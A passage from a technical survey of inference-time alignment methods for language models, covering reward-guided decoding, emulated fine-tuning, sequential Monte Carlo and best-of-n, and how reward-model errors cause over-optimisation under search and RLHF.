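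In the three-response example, suppose B and C share a first token. Its probability under the reference model is 0.25 + 0.05 = 0.30. After that token, the reference model produces B with probability 5/6 and C with probability 1/6. At β = 1, the average of exp(r) is (5/6) × 2.72 + (1/6) × 7.39 = 3.50, so the token's value is log 3.50 = 1.25. A's first token has a value of 0. Multiplying each first token's reference probability by its average exp(r) gives weights of 0.70 × 1 = 0.70 for A's token and 0.30 × 3.50 = 1.05 for the shared token. Dividing by their sum raises the shared token's probability from 0.30 to 0.60. The same rule at the second token gives B 65% and C 35% of that 0.60, so their overall probabilities are 0.39 and 0.21, which match the target.

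The value V approaches the average reward of the completions (1.17 for the shared token) as β grows, and the reward of the best completion (2) as β approaches zero.

Using the plain average at every β can make the sampler favour the wrong token. *Q♯* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two possible first tokens. The left one always leads to a reward of 0.1. The right one leads to a reward of 1 in 5% of the reference model's completions and 0 in the rest. The averages are 0.10 and 0.05, so a sampler guided by them favours the left token, and stronger steering increases that preference. But at β = 0.1, the exact value of the right token is 0.70, because the sampler will still be steering at the next step and can make the rewarding completion almost certain.

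### Why ordinary reward models fall short

V(s) depends on how the response ends, which the model has not generated yet. One could estimate it by sampling completions for each candidate token and scoring them with an ordinary reward model. For a 128-token response with ten candidates per step and one completion each, this requires generating about 81,000 extra tokens. Practical methods therefore replace V with something that takes less compute.

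The simplest substitute is the reward model's score for the unfinished text. *ARGS* (Khanov, Burapacheep and Li, 2024) takes the k most likely next tokens and appends each to the text so far. It adds w times the reward model's score for the extended text to the language model's score for the token, then picks the token with the highest total or samples among the candidates. The weight w corresponds to 1/β. With a seven-billion-parameter model, w = 1.5 and k = 10, this raised the average reward by about 20% compared with always choosing the most likely token, as scored by the same reward model that guided the decoding. Beyond a certain w, the reward fell and the answers became less coherent. Raising k to 40 gave nearly the same result.

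The weakness is that a reward model is trained to score only complete responses. *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* (2024) proves that such a model can assign arbitrary scores to partial ones. In the example, a loss that compares only A, B and C doesn't constrain the score of the token that B and C share. A developer can also train the model on partial texts, giving each the label of the full response it came from, but an opening may then be labeled bad only because of what followed it.

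*Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* (2025) proposes scoring a prefix by its best possible completion. Training adds the constraint that a prefix's score must equal the highest score among its one-token extensions. This score corresponds to the limit of V as β approaches zero, so it is better suited to finding the single best response than to sampling at moderate β.

### Learning the value of a prefix

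Controlled decoding trains a separate network, the prefix scorer, to predict the final reward of an unfinished response. *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (Mudgal, Lee and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways to train it. In the first, the reference model writes complete responses, a reward model scores them, and the prefix scorer learns to predict each response's reward from every prefix. In the second, the scorer's predictions for longer prefixes serve as training targets for shorter ones, because a prefix's expected reward is the average of the expected rewards after each possible next token, weighted by the token's probability. The responses used in the second method can come from an existing dataset.

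Both versions estimate the plain average, so they have the problem that Zhou and colleagues identified. Mudgal and colleagues prove that their rule is optimal for an objective that considers one token at a time and assumes that the unguided reference model will finish the response. They acknowledge that this objective differs from that of RLHF.

Zhou and colleagues instead train a network to predict the whole distribution of final rewards, from which they can calculate V at any β. When the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, the network only has to predict the probability p of success, and the multiplier for a token is

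p exp(1/β) + 1 − p

At β = 0.1, the sampler multiplies a token's probability by 441 if the token's chance p of leading to a correct answer is 0.02, and by 221 if p is 0.01. So when steering is strong, the multiplier is nearly proportional to p.

A value network trained only on the reference model's text may also be unreliable on the prefixes that steering produces. Zhou and colleagues therefore start responses with the guided sampler, let the reference model finish them, and retrain the value network on the results. A second round of this raised validation accuracy on school mathematics from 82.3% to 83.5%.

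On the same benchmark's test set, the complete method raised the accuracy of an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model from 69.1% to 78.4%, with a KL divergence of 2.65 nats. Guidance by plain averages reached 77.8%, with a divergence of 6.39 nats. The two versions also differed in their training data and loss, so the choice of value function may not explain the whole difference. The value network had only one billion parameters. A network of that size also raised the accuracy of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on harder problems from 60.6% to 63.1%.

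### Token-level reward models

A token-level reward model learns directly from preference pairs and needs no sampled completions. Xu, Sehwag and colleagues (2024), in *GenARM*, write the reward of a response as a sum of log-probabilities from a second language model, π_r:

r(x, y) = Σ_i log π_r(y_i | x, y_1, …, y_{i−1})

The method fits this sum with the usual Bradley–Terry loss. During generation, it multiplies each next-token probability from the main model by π_r raised to the power 1/β, then rescales the results so that the probabilities sum to 1. Each step takes one pass through each model, which gives probabilities for the whole vocabulary.

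Xu and colleagues prove that rewards of this form can represent any set of Bradley–Terry preferences and can therefore define any tilted distribution. But the proof concerns complete responses, and rescaling at every token gives a different distribution. In the three-response example at β = 1, if the training loss has no extra scaling, a perfectly fitted π_r gives A, B and C probabilities proportional to exp(r), or 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67. The first token shared by B and C then has probability 0.91 under π_r. Combining this with the reference model's probability of 0.30 gives 0.81, well above the target of 0.60. The final output is 19% A, 53% B and 29% C, compared with 40%, 39% and 21% in the target. This happens because the token's probability under π_r is a sum over the possible endings that doesn't weight them by how often the reference model writes them.

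Shen, Mao and colleagues (2026) raise a different objection in *LLMdoctor*. A label for a whole response doesn't show which tokens earned it, so training may assign high rewards to neutral words such as "and" because this raises the response's total reward. They prompt the main model once to be helpful and once to be unhelpful, and measure how much each token's log-probability differs between the two. Tokens with a large difference get a positive reward in preferred responses and a negative one in rejected responses, and all other tokens get zero. A small model trained on these rewards then guides the main model. When tokens with small differences also received rewards, the method's win rate against a DPO model fell from 61.0% to 56.6%.

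Shen and colleagues also argue that the large model ends up imitating the small one. This is true in the limit of strong steering, because the factor from π_r then outweighs the main model's probabilities.

Token-level guidance makes it easy to combine goals. A developer can train one reward model for helpfulness and another for harmlessness, then adjust each model's exponent for each user without retraining. According to *UniARM* (2026), PARM, a later method, combines parameters within a single reward model instead of combining the outputs of several.

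### Borrowing the effect of tuning from a small model

Emulated fine-tuning takes its guidance from two existing models. Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models*, compare a small tuned model with its untuned version and apply the ratio to a large untuned model:

π(t|s) ∝ π_large(t|s) × π_small, tuned(t|s) / π_small, untuned(t|s)

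As in DPO, the logarithm of the ratio serves as an implicit reward. One of their illustrations is a question about where the cellist Yo-Yo Ma was born. With invented probabilities, the calculation might look like this:

| Next token | Large, untuned | Small, untuned | Small, tuned | Ratio | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1955 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Paris | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 1.75 | 0.67 |
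| Boston | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 2.00 | 0.25 |

The large model ranks Paris above other cities but tends to continue with the year. The small tuned model favours a place, which is what the question calls for, but ranks the wrong one first. Combining their predictions favours Paris, the correct answer.

If all three models had the same size and the same untuned weights, the formula would return the tuned model exactly. When the sizes differ, rescaling at each token is an approximation, as in GenARM. Across three model families, the combination closed nearly 70% of the gap in factual accuracy between a small tuned model and a large tuned one, as judged by GPT-4. Gains in helpfulness depended more on the size of the tuned model. Each token requires one pass through the large model and two through small ones. When the small tuned model drafted several tokens at a time for the full combination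 to check, generation was up to about 2.5 times as fast.

*Alignment-Aware Decoding* (Berdoz, Lanzendörfer et al., 2026) applies the ratio to a DPO-trained model, choosing the token whose probability training increased by the largest factor. Used alone, this rule produces degenerate text because it can favor very unlikely tokens. A token that rises from 0.00001 to 0.0001 has a ratio of 10, while a sensible one that rises from 0.5 to 0.8 has only 1.6. The method therefore considers only tokens whose probability under the DPO model is at least a set fraction of the highest one. It adds search to DPO training rather than replacing it.

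### Small errors over many tokens

Small errors in a value function can add up over a long response. Rohatgi and colleagues describe a task in which the reference model picks a, b or c with equal probability at each step and the response must contain no c. The target distribution therefore uses a and b equally often. If the value function overrates every prefix ending in a by 10%, the sampler picks a 52.4% of the time. After 100 tokens, the expected excess of a's is only about half a standard deviation of the count under the target. After 10,000 tokens it is almost five, so nearly all the sampler's responses contain more a's than nearly all the target's.

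The errors do not accumulate in this way if the estimated values are consistent, that is, if they are the exact values for some other reward. The ratio between a tuned model and its own reference model has this property. Rohatgi and colleagues suggest that this is why implicit values often guide generation better than separately trained ones. The property no longer holds exactly when a ratio from small models is used to steer a large one.

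Their remedy is to let the sampler delete tokens. At each step, it can either add a token, with the usual weight, or remove the last one, with a weight equal to the estimated exp(V/β) of the current prefix. If the continuations of a prefix have low estimates, the sampler is more likely to delete the prefix's last token. If the sampler has the exact reward for finished responses, the responses it returns can follow π* as closely as desired, even when the estimates for partial responses are off by a constant factor.

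The number of steps grows at least as fast as the square of the response's length. For 200 tokens, that is 40,000 steps, ignoring constant factors. Rohatgi and colleagues tested the method only on small tasks, such as writing Python test cases with a half-billion-parameter model. On that task, it matched the target's distribution of lengths better than ordinary guided sampling did, and the two methods matched the distribution of data types about equally well.

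### Keeping the best block or beam

Search can also choose among blocks of several tokens. In the blockwise method of Mudgal and colleagues, the reference model generates K continuations of M tokens each. The method keeps the one the prefix scorer rates highest and repeats the process from there. A user can start reading after the first block, whereas best-of-n must finish every response before showing one.

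The effect of selection compounds from block to block. Choosing among four continuations at each of eight blocks generates only as many tokens as best-of-4, but its KL divergence from the base model can reach 8 × 0.64 = 5.1 nats, about the same as best-of-440. Mudgal and colleagues matched best-of-n's reward with up to ten times fewer samples.

Drawing the most samples for the first blocks seems to work best. *Adaptive Blockwise Search* (Quamar, Areeb et al., 2025) compared schedules with equal budgets, for example three candidates at each of four blocks against six, three, two and one. Sampling more candidates early worked better than spreading them evenly, and sampling more of them late worked worst. The front-loaded schedule had a higher win rate than best-of-30 with the same budget in 31 of 32 combinations of model and dataset. This fits the earlier evidence that preference training changes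 the first tokens of a response most.

Keeping only one block makes an early misjudgment permanent. Beam search keeps k partial responses, extends each in k ways, scores all k² results and keeps the best k. With k = 4, it generates 16 blocks for every block of the final answer. Tree search methods generalise this by varying which branches they extend and how far. Both are designed to find high-scoring responses, not to sample from the tilted distribution.

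### Resampling particles

Sequential Monte Carlo also carries N partial responses, called particles, but keeps them in proportion to their weights. If the reference model proposes each next token, the particle's weight is multiplied by

exp((V(new prefix) − V(old prefix))/β)

*Power-SMC* (Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues, 2026) applies the technique to power sampling and resamples when the effective sample size falls below a threshold. This size is 1/ΣW_i², where W_i are the weights after rescaling to sum to 1. Four particles with weights of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 have an effective size of 1.9, so they are about as useful as two equally weighted particles. To resample, the algorithm draws four new particles from the old ones in proportion to their weights. On average, the new set contains 2.8 copies of the first particle and 0.4 of each of the others. The algorithm then makes all the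 weights equal, and the copies diverge as the model adds different tokens. At the end, the algorithm returns one particle, chosen in proportion to its weight.

*Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024) trains "twist functions" to approximate exp(V/β) for unfinished text. The final weights can use the actual reward, so with enough particles the output approaches π* even if the twist functions are inaccurate. With few particles, a poor estimate can permanently eliminate a promising response before it is finished.

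### Cost, access and hidden training

The methods differ in how much computation they need per token of the final answer and in whether they need the main model's token probabilities. The compute figures below exclude any reduction from drafting tokens with a small model.

| Method | Cost per token of the answer | Token probabilities needed? |
|---|---|---|
| ARGS | One main-model pass and k reward-model passes | Yes |
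| Controlled decoding, token by token | One main-model pass, plus one value-network pass for all tokens or one per candidate | Yes |
| GenARM, LLMdoctor | One main-model pass and one guide-model pass | Yes |
| Emulated fine-tuning | One large-model pass and two small-model passes | Yes |
| Blockwise best-of-K | K main-model passes, plus K scores per block | No |
| Beam search with k beams | k² main-model passes, plus k² scores per block | No |
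| Sequential Monte Carlo | N main-model passes, plus N value estimates at each weighting step | Only if something other than the reference model proposes the tokens |

The methods that don't need probabilities still need an interface that can continue a partial response. Methods that combine several models' probabilities normally need the models to share a vocabulary.

The compute ARGS needs depends heavily on k. With a reward model as large as the main model and k = 10, each token takes about as much compute as 11 ordinary ones. *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (2026) ran ARGS with k = 25. Passes through the main model also account for only part of the running time. Li and colleagues use a small DPO-trained model to propose tokens for a large one. For a response of up to 128 tokens, their method needed 86 passes through Llama-3-8B, compared with 128 for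 ordinary generation, but it took 10.7 seconds instead of 6.5 because the small model also had to run. Best-of-10 took 58 seconds and a tree search took 48.

Most of these methods leave the main model unchanged but still involve preference training. GenARM trains its reward model on the same preference pairs that DPO would use to train the main model, with nearly the same loss. Emulated fine-tuning needs a small, already tuned model, and in the Llama 2 experiments that tuning included RLHF. Controlled decoding trains a value network on top of an existing reward model, much as PPO does. Berdoz and colleagues describe a tree search that reuses the value network from PPO training.

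Training a smaller model to steer a larger one can still save a lot of compute. Li and colleagues trained a 125-million-parameter model to steer one with 6.7 billion parameters, and Xu and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter reward model to guide a 70-billion-parameter model. Mudgal and colleagues found that a prefix scorer still helped when they used it with a different base model without retraining, even though the values it had learned were averages over the original model's completions.

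## What happens when the reward model is wrong

Choosing the highest-scoring response favours both good responses and responses whose scores are too high. Suppose each score is the true reward plus an independent error, both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The winner of best-of-16 then scores about 2.5 above the average response, and half of that lead is error. Khalaf and colleagues compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated what the item is worth.

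In this example, true reward still rises with n, by about 71% as much as it would with a perfect reward model. True reward can fall only if the errors have a different pattern, such as being concentrated among the highest scores. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) describes how this can happen with length. If longer answers are better throughout the training data, the reward model may keep rewarding length beyond the point where it helps.

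Suppose that a response's true reward equals its percentile by score, except that the top 1% of responses are worthless. Best-of-n then gives these averages:

| n | 1 | 4 | 10 | 64 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average percentile by score | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Average true reward | 0.49 | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.51 | 0.08 |

### The curves of 2022

Measuring over-optimisation with human judges takes a very large number of labels, so Gao and colleagues instead treated the scores of a six-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project as the true reward. That model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and the researchers used 90% of them to train smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised against the smaller models with best-of-n or PPO and recorded the scores from both the smaller models and the six-billion-parameter model.

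The smaller model's score kept rising, while the true reward rose and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, two formulas fitted the gain in true reward:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here α and β are fitted constants, and β is not the weight of the KL penalty. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.2, the peak is at d = 2.5, a KL divergence of 6.25 nats, which takes about 1,400 samples to reach. Returning to zero would take about 200 billion samples. The reinforcement-learning curve peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1).

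Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000 and tested it up to n = 60,000. The reinforcement-learning formula probably fails near the starting point, where its slope is infinite. Larger reward models had smaller β and higher peaks in true reward. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. A larger policy gained less from optimisation, but its true reward peaked at almost the same divergence.

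### Why equal divergence is not equal optimisation

At a given KL divergence, PPO had gained less true reward than best-of-n, and its true reward peaked at a higher divergence. This doesn't make PPO safer, because KL divergence counts every change in the model's behaviour, including changes unrelated to the reward. If a trained model always used an opening phrase that the reference model used in 1% of its answers, that change alone would add 4.6 nats. Best-of-64 diverges by at most 3.2 nats, and nearly all of that goes towards a higher score.

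In best-of-n, the divergence grows with the logarithm of n, because every sample comes from the reference model. In PPO, each update starts from the previous one, and without a penalty the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. When Gao and colleagues plotted true reward against the reward model's score instead, the two methods looked much more alike. PPO had less true reward than best-of-n at low reward model scores but reached a higher peak.

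In the same experiments, a KL penalty raised the reward model's score at a given divergence but not the true reward, so its effect on true reward was the same as stopping training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings. Zheng and colleagues, by contrast, could not keep PPO stable for long without penalizing either divergence or low entropy.

### How much optimisation the data can support

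Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons helped, but they found no simple formula for the effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive one from a simplified model in which the true rewards of different responses are independent and normally distributed. With M comparisons and a divergence of at most K nats, the gain in true reward cannot exceed

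σ √(2 min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

where σ is the standard deviation of true reward and p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. M comparisons can involve at most 2M responses, and in this model they give no information about any others. The best of m normal draws improves only with the square root of log m.

With p = 0.01 and 100,000 comparisons, the ceiling is 3.9σ, and increasing the divergence beyond 7.6 nats cannot raise it. A thousand times as many comparisons would raise the ceiling to 5.4σ and the largest useful divergence to 14.5 nats. A developer should therefore allow more optimisation as the data grows, but only in proportion to the logarithm of its size.

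In the experiments, a 70-billion-parameter reward model supplied the true reward, and models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters learned from 600 to 300,000 of its comparisons. With n tuned up to 8,192, the best true reward closely followed the square root of log M, though log M fitted almost as well for the smallest model. The pattern persisted when simulated label noise reversed about a third of the preferences. It also persisted when Aouad and colleagues replaced best-of-n with an approximation of the tilted distribution, so the amount of data seems to limit RLHF's ideal target in the same way. The researchers did not train any policies or use human labels.

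### DPO can over-optimise too

DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but its results can still get worse with more optimisation. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia models on Reddit summaries with DPO and two similar methods that use different losses, IPO and SLiC. For each method, they tried seven strengths of the penalty for diverging from the starting model. As the divergence grew, the win rate against human summaries rose and then fell. With weak penalties, the largest models often did best after only a quarter of one pass through the data.

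Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates well, although a quadratic in d fitted them about equally well. IPO was less prone to the problem, and the 6.9-billion-parameter model trained with it showed little or no decline. The win rates of smaller models declined sooner.

The decline has a different cause in DPO than in PPO, where the reward model misjudges newly sampled responses. In DPO, the recorded pairs barely constrain the probabilities of unseen responses, and any error in the implicit reward is also an error in the policy. Developers may not notice the decline during training, because neither the loss nor the implicit reward's accuracy predicted the win rate among models of the same size. Correcting for length did not prevent the decline.

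### The best that best-of-n can guarantee

Gao and colleagues' curves describe particular models, whereas *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* examines what any method could achieve with an imperfect reward model. It measures the shortfall in average true reward compared with some better policy. Two quantities determine how small that shortfall can be. The first, ε, is the root-mean-square error of the reward model's scores on samples from the reference model. The second, the coverage coefficient C, is the ratio of a response's probability under the better policy to its probability under the reference model, averaged over the better policy's responses; a large C means poor coverage.

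If true rewards lie between 0 and 1, the shortfall of best-of-n is at most of the order of

C/n + √n × ε

where constants and logarithms are left out. The first term shrinks as more samples make it likelier that a good response is among them. The second grows because best-of-n can make a response up to n times as likely, which can multiply the average squared error by n. For C = 16 and ε = 0.01:

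| n | C/n | √n × ε | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.000 | 0.040 | 1.040 |
| 217 | 0.074 | 0.147 | 0.221 |
| 1,000 | 0.016 | 0.316 | 0.332 |

The sum is smallest near n = 217. At n = 16 the guarantee is empty, since no shortfall can exceed 1.

No method can guarantee a shortfall below ¼√C × ε, which is 0.01 here. This lower limit is proportional to ε, whereas the guarantee for a well-tuned best-of-n is proportional to ε^(2/3). Making the reward model 1,000 times as accurate would divide the lower limit by 1,000 but the best-of-n guarantee by only 100. The paper constructs cases in which best-of-n does this badly, so a tighter proof could not close the gap.

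Best-of-n does much better if the better policy makes no response more than C times as likely. The first term then becomes exp(−n/C), which shrinks far faster as n grows. This condition holds when answers are either right or wrong. If the reference model is right one time in 16, removing its wrong answers makes every correct answer 16 times as likely, so C = 16. With n = 74, the two terms are 0.01 and 0.09, for a total of about 0.10 instead of 0.22.

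### A sampler based on the χ² divergence

The paper's alternative replaces the KL penalty with a penalty on the χ² divergence, which is half the average of (π/π_ref − 1)² over the reference model's responses. The best policy under this penalty is

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × max(0, (r(x, y) − λ)/β)

where λ is the number that makes the probabilities sum to 1. The multiplier grows in a straight line with the score, whereas the multiplier in the tilted distribution grows exponentially.

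The algorithm draws n responses and scores them. It then sorts the scores to find the λ for which the multipliers average 1, and calculates the largest multiplier any response could have, (r_max − λ)/β. It then draws responses, accepts each with probability equal to its multiplier divided by that maximum, and returns the first one it accepts. If it accepts none of n responses, it returns one more random draw.

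In the three-response example at β = 1, λ is −0.65 and the multipliers for A, B and C are 0.65, 1.65 and 2.65. The acceptance probabilities are therefore 0.25, 0.62 and 1, and the output is 46% A, 41% B and 13% C. If the reward model mistakenly gave C a score of 10 instead of 2, the tilted distribution would return C 99.9% of the time, but the χ² policy would return it only 51% of the time.

With a suitable β, the method's guarantee matches the lower limit up to a constant factor, and for a fixed β it does not worsen as n grows. The method needs roughly r_max/β samples, compared with exp(r_max/β) for exact sampling from the tilted distribution. In the example with C = 16 and ε = 0.01, the ideal β is ε/√C = 0.0025, which requires about 400 samples, ignoring constants and logarithms. The ideal β depends on C and ε, which developers don't know, so they still have to tune it.

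The paper compared the two methods on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with Phi-3-Mini as the reference model. The figures show the change in accuracy relative to the reference model:

| Reward model | Best-of-8,192 | χ² sampler |
|---|---|---|
| OASST, 1.4 billion parameters | −5.6% | +0.9% |
| Gemma, 2 billion | +4.1% | +5.6% |
| Llama, 3 billion | +12.1% | +12.0% |
| ARMO, 7 billion | +13.1% | +12.4% |

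The χ² sampler prevented the loss with the weakest reward model but brought no clear benefit with the two strongest. The comparison favours the sampler, because the researchers chose the best β but fixed n at 8,192. The theory predicts only a small benefit, since the answers to these problems are either right or wrong.

### Win rate changes the verdict

Sriraman and Block, by contrast, find that well-tuned best-of-n is close to optimal, because they measure win rate and the reward model's pairwise error, which is the share of response pairs it ranks wrongly. They prefer pairwise error partly because multiplying every score by ten can greatly increase the squared error without changing the pairwise error or the response best-of-n picks.

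They also construct cases where the χ² sampler's shortfall in win rate can be made any number of times larger than that of their own method, which picks at random from a top fraction of the samples. They point out that in the earlier experiments, a tuned best-of-n mostly outperformed the χ² sampler, either in accuracy or in the number of samples needed.

Both results can be true. For example, suppose 999 responses in 1,000 have true rewards between 0 and 0.01, and the remaining one has a reward of 1. A policy that always returns the best of the ordinary responses has a win rate of about 99.9% against the reference model. A policy that always returns the exceptional response has a win rate of 99.95%. The win rates differ by only 0.05 percentage points, but the first policy's average reward is 0.01 instead of 1.

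The papers also make different assumptions about the reward model, one about its pairwise error and the other about its squared error, and neither assumption implies the other. For example, tiny errors can reorder many nearly equal responses, making the pairwise error large while the squared error stays small. When answers are only right or wrong, win rate and average reward measure the same thing, and both papers find that best-of-n is close to optimal when n is tuned. Both also find that best-of-n can get worse when n is too large.

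### When errors are too large for a KL penalty

RLHF relies on the KL penalty to limit the damage from reward errors. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that the penalty can fail when scores are heavy-tailed, meaning the probability of an extreme score falls more slowly than any exponential. A policy can then have an arbitrarily high average score while its KL divergence from the reference model stays arbitrarily close to zero.

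Suppose the reference model produces a score above t with probability 1/t². Scores above 10,000 then occur once in 100 million responses. A policy that produces them once in 1,000 responses, and otherwise behaves like the reference model, raises the average score by at least 10 with a KL divergence of about 0.01 nats. If the extreme scores are errors, the higher average doesn't mean the responses are better. With an exponential tail, where the probability is e^(−t), producing scores above 10,000 at the same rate would require a divergence of about 10 nats.

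Selecting responses by score has a similar weakness. Kwa and colleagues also consider accepting only responses that score above a threshold. If the reward model's errors are independent of true reward and have a much heavier tail, the average true reward of the accepted responses falls back to the reference model's average as the threshold rises. The highest scores are then almost entirely due to large errors, so best-of-n with a very large n should have the same problem.

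The outcome is much better when errors are independent and light-tailed. If true reward is also light-tailed and has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty increases true reward without limit. Kwa and colleagues tested two public reward models, and their scores looked mostly light-tailed. They also searched for token sequences that one of the models, Starling 7B-alpha, overrated. The highest-scoring sequence they found scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33, but producing it 1% of the time would require 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average score by only about 0.02.

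These tests make the worst case unlikely for those models, though light-tailed scores don't prove that the errors are light-tailed. The errors are probably not independent of true reward. The theorem shows that bad policies with low divergence exist, but not that training finds them. A developer can rule out this particular failure by using a reward with an upper limit.

### Penalising unfamiliar responses

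The χ² sampler treats all departures from the reference model alike, whether or not the reward model is likely to be wrong about them. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, consider this too conservative. They instead train a small network on ordinary responses from the language model to predict the reward model's internal features. Its predictions should be worse for unusual responses, so they subtract a multiple of its error from the reward model's score for each response, then choose the response with the highest adjusted score.

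They trained this network only on GSM8K and tested it on three benchmarks with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and the OASST reward model, the weakest in the earlier comparison. Each cell gives the highest accuracy at any n, followed by the accuracy at n = 512:

| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3%, 71.5% | 11.5%, 8.5% | 17.3%, 1.7% |
| Prediction error alone | 81.3%, 80.3% | 13.6%, 11.9% | 22.9%, 22.1% |
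| Both | 82.6%, 81.1% | 12.3%, 10.1% | 18.5%, 11.0% |

The combination worked best on GSM8K. On the two harder benchmarks, ignoring the reward model worked better than using it, which suggests that its scores there were mostly misleading. The penalty reduced the harm from using those scores but did not make them useful.

Part of the improvement may come from answer format, because a network that has learned what ordinary answers look like will penalise missing formatting as well as bad reasoning. In one example from Yu and colleagues, the reward model ranked a long, wrong answer first even though it lacked the required final line. The penalty moved it to 996th out of 1,000. Larger networks predicted the features more accurately but gave slightly lower accuracy on GSM8K, probably because they also predicted the features of unusual responses well.

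### Choosing n

A developer can also keep using ordinary best-of-n and stop increasing n before true reward starts to fall. Khalaf and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, average true reward has at most one turning point as n increases. It may rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. In the example where the top 1% of responses are worthless, the only turning point lies between n = 9 and n = 10.

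Their algorithm, HedgeTune, finds this point from a set of responses that have both reward-model scores and true rewards. For soft best-of-n, it keeps n fixed and adjusts how strongly the selection favours high scores. The drawback is that someone has to supply the true rewards or good substitutes for them. The best n may also differ between prompts, and an average of single-peaked curves can have more than one peak.

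### Correcting errors in search and in training

With best-of-64, a bad answer that the reference model gives once in a million attempts appears at most 64 times in a million, however high its score. PPO has no such cap. Once it samples a bad answer with a high score, the updated policy gives that answer more often, and training can then reinforce it further.

Errors are also easier to undo in search. If a developer notices that the reward model misjudges medical questions, they can immediately lower n for those questions or switch to another reward model. After training, the error is in the weights, and the developer has to return to an earlier checkpoint or train the model further to remove it. Because the model uses the same weights for every prompt, bad habits it learned on prompts the reward model misjudged can also spread to prompts the reward model judged correctly.

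The advantage of training is that developers can collect new labels as the model changes. Gao and colleagues estimate the benefit by dividing a run of total distance d into k rounds, with a newly trained reward model for each. If the constants stay the same and the distances add up, each round contributes (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)), and the total is

d(α − β log d + β log k)

With α = 1, β = 0.2 and d = 10, one round gains 5.4 and four rounds gain 8.2. The formula cannot hold for large k, because the gain it predicts grows without limit. New labels also leave α unchanged, so they do not remove the independent errors that make the winner's score too high from the start.

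New labels can also improve search, if people judge the responses it selects and the developer retrains the reward model on those judgments. The candidates still come from the same reference model, so old labels stay relevant. But during training, the policy moves towards kinds of responses that the earlier labels did not cover, so the reward model needs new labels to remain accurate on them.

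## How much of the trained model's gain search recovers

Suppose a reference model wins 40% of its comparisons with a fixed opponent, preference training raises this to 60%, and search from the unchanged reference model reaches 55%. Search has then recovered three quarters of the gain:

recovery = (search − reference) / (trained − reference)

The share of the trained model's gain that search recovers is easy to inflate. If the model is badly trained, its gain is small, so search appears to recover more of it. A poor sampling setting for the reference model also raises the share, because search gets credit for an improvement that a better setting would have produced without search. In a fair comparison, both methods start from the same reference model, use the same preference data and are scored by the same judge, which should not also supply the reward. Experimenters should also report the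 total computation, since training happens once and search runs for every answer. Few published comparisons meet all these conditions.

### Early comparisons with PPO

An early comparison at OpenAI favoured search. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) trained GPT-3 to answer questions from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five" using a text-based web browser. The model first learned to imitate about 6,000 human demonstrations. A reward model trained on about 16,000 comparisons then scored answers for both PPO and best-of-n. For the 175-billion-parameter model, best-of-64 won 68% of comparisons with the imitation-trained model, and PPO won 58%. Under the Bradley–Terry model, these win rates correspond to reward gains of 0.75 and 0.32, so search gained more than twice as much as PPO.

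Nakano and colleagues suggest that the extra attempts may help simply because they use more computation. The web is also unpredictable, and a system with 64 attempts can visit many more sites and judge afterwards which visits were useful. Ordinary chat answers don't depend on which sites a system happens to visit, so the result may not carry over to them. PPO helped somewhat when little computation was available for each answer, but adding it to best-of-n brought no significant benefit.

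Two years later, PPO beat best-of-n in *AlpacaFarm*. Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 10,000 instructions and collected preference pairs for another 10,000. In human evaluation, PPO raised the model's win rate against OpenAI's Davinci003 from 44% to 55%. Best-of-n with 1,024 samples finished behind PPO but ahead of the other trained methods. A reward model trained on so few comparisons may not be reliable enough to choose among that many samples, so a smaller n might have done better.

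In *AlpacaFarm*, a single GPT-4 prompt agreed with human labellers about as often as the labellers agreed with one another (65% against 66%). But its labels were more consistent than human ones, and experiments that used them gave misleading results about over-optimisation. Dubois and colleagues therefore simulated 13 different annotators and randomly reversed a quarter of the training labels. A comparison that relies on one consistent AI labeller can hide the damage from heavy optimisation, whether in training or in search.

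### Selecting a response without scores

Ordinary best-of-n needs a single score for each response, but some sets of preferences can't be represented by such scores. Suppose a third of labellers rank three answers D, E, F, a third rank them E, F, D, and a third rank them F, D, E. Each labeller is consistent, but two thirds prefer D to E, two thirds prefer E to F, and two thirds prefer F to D. No set of scores can agree with all three majorities.

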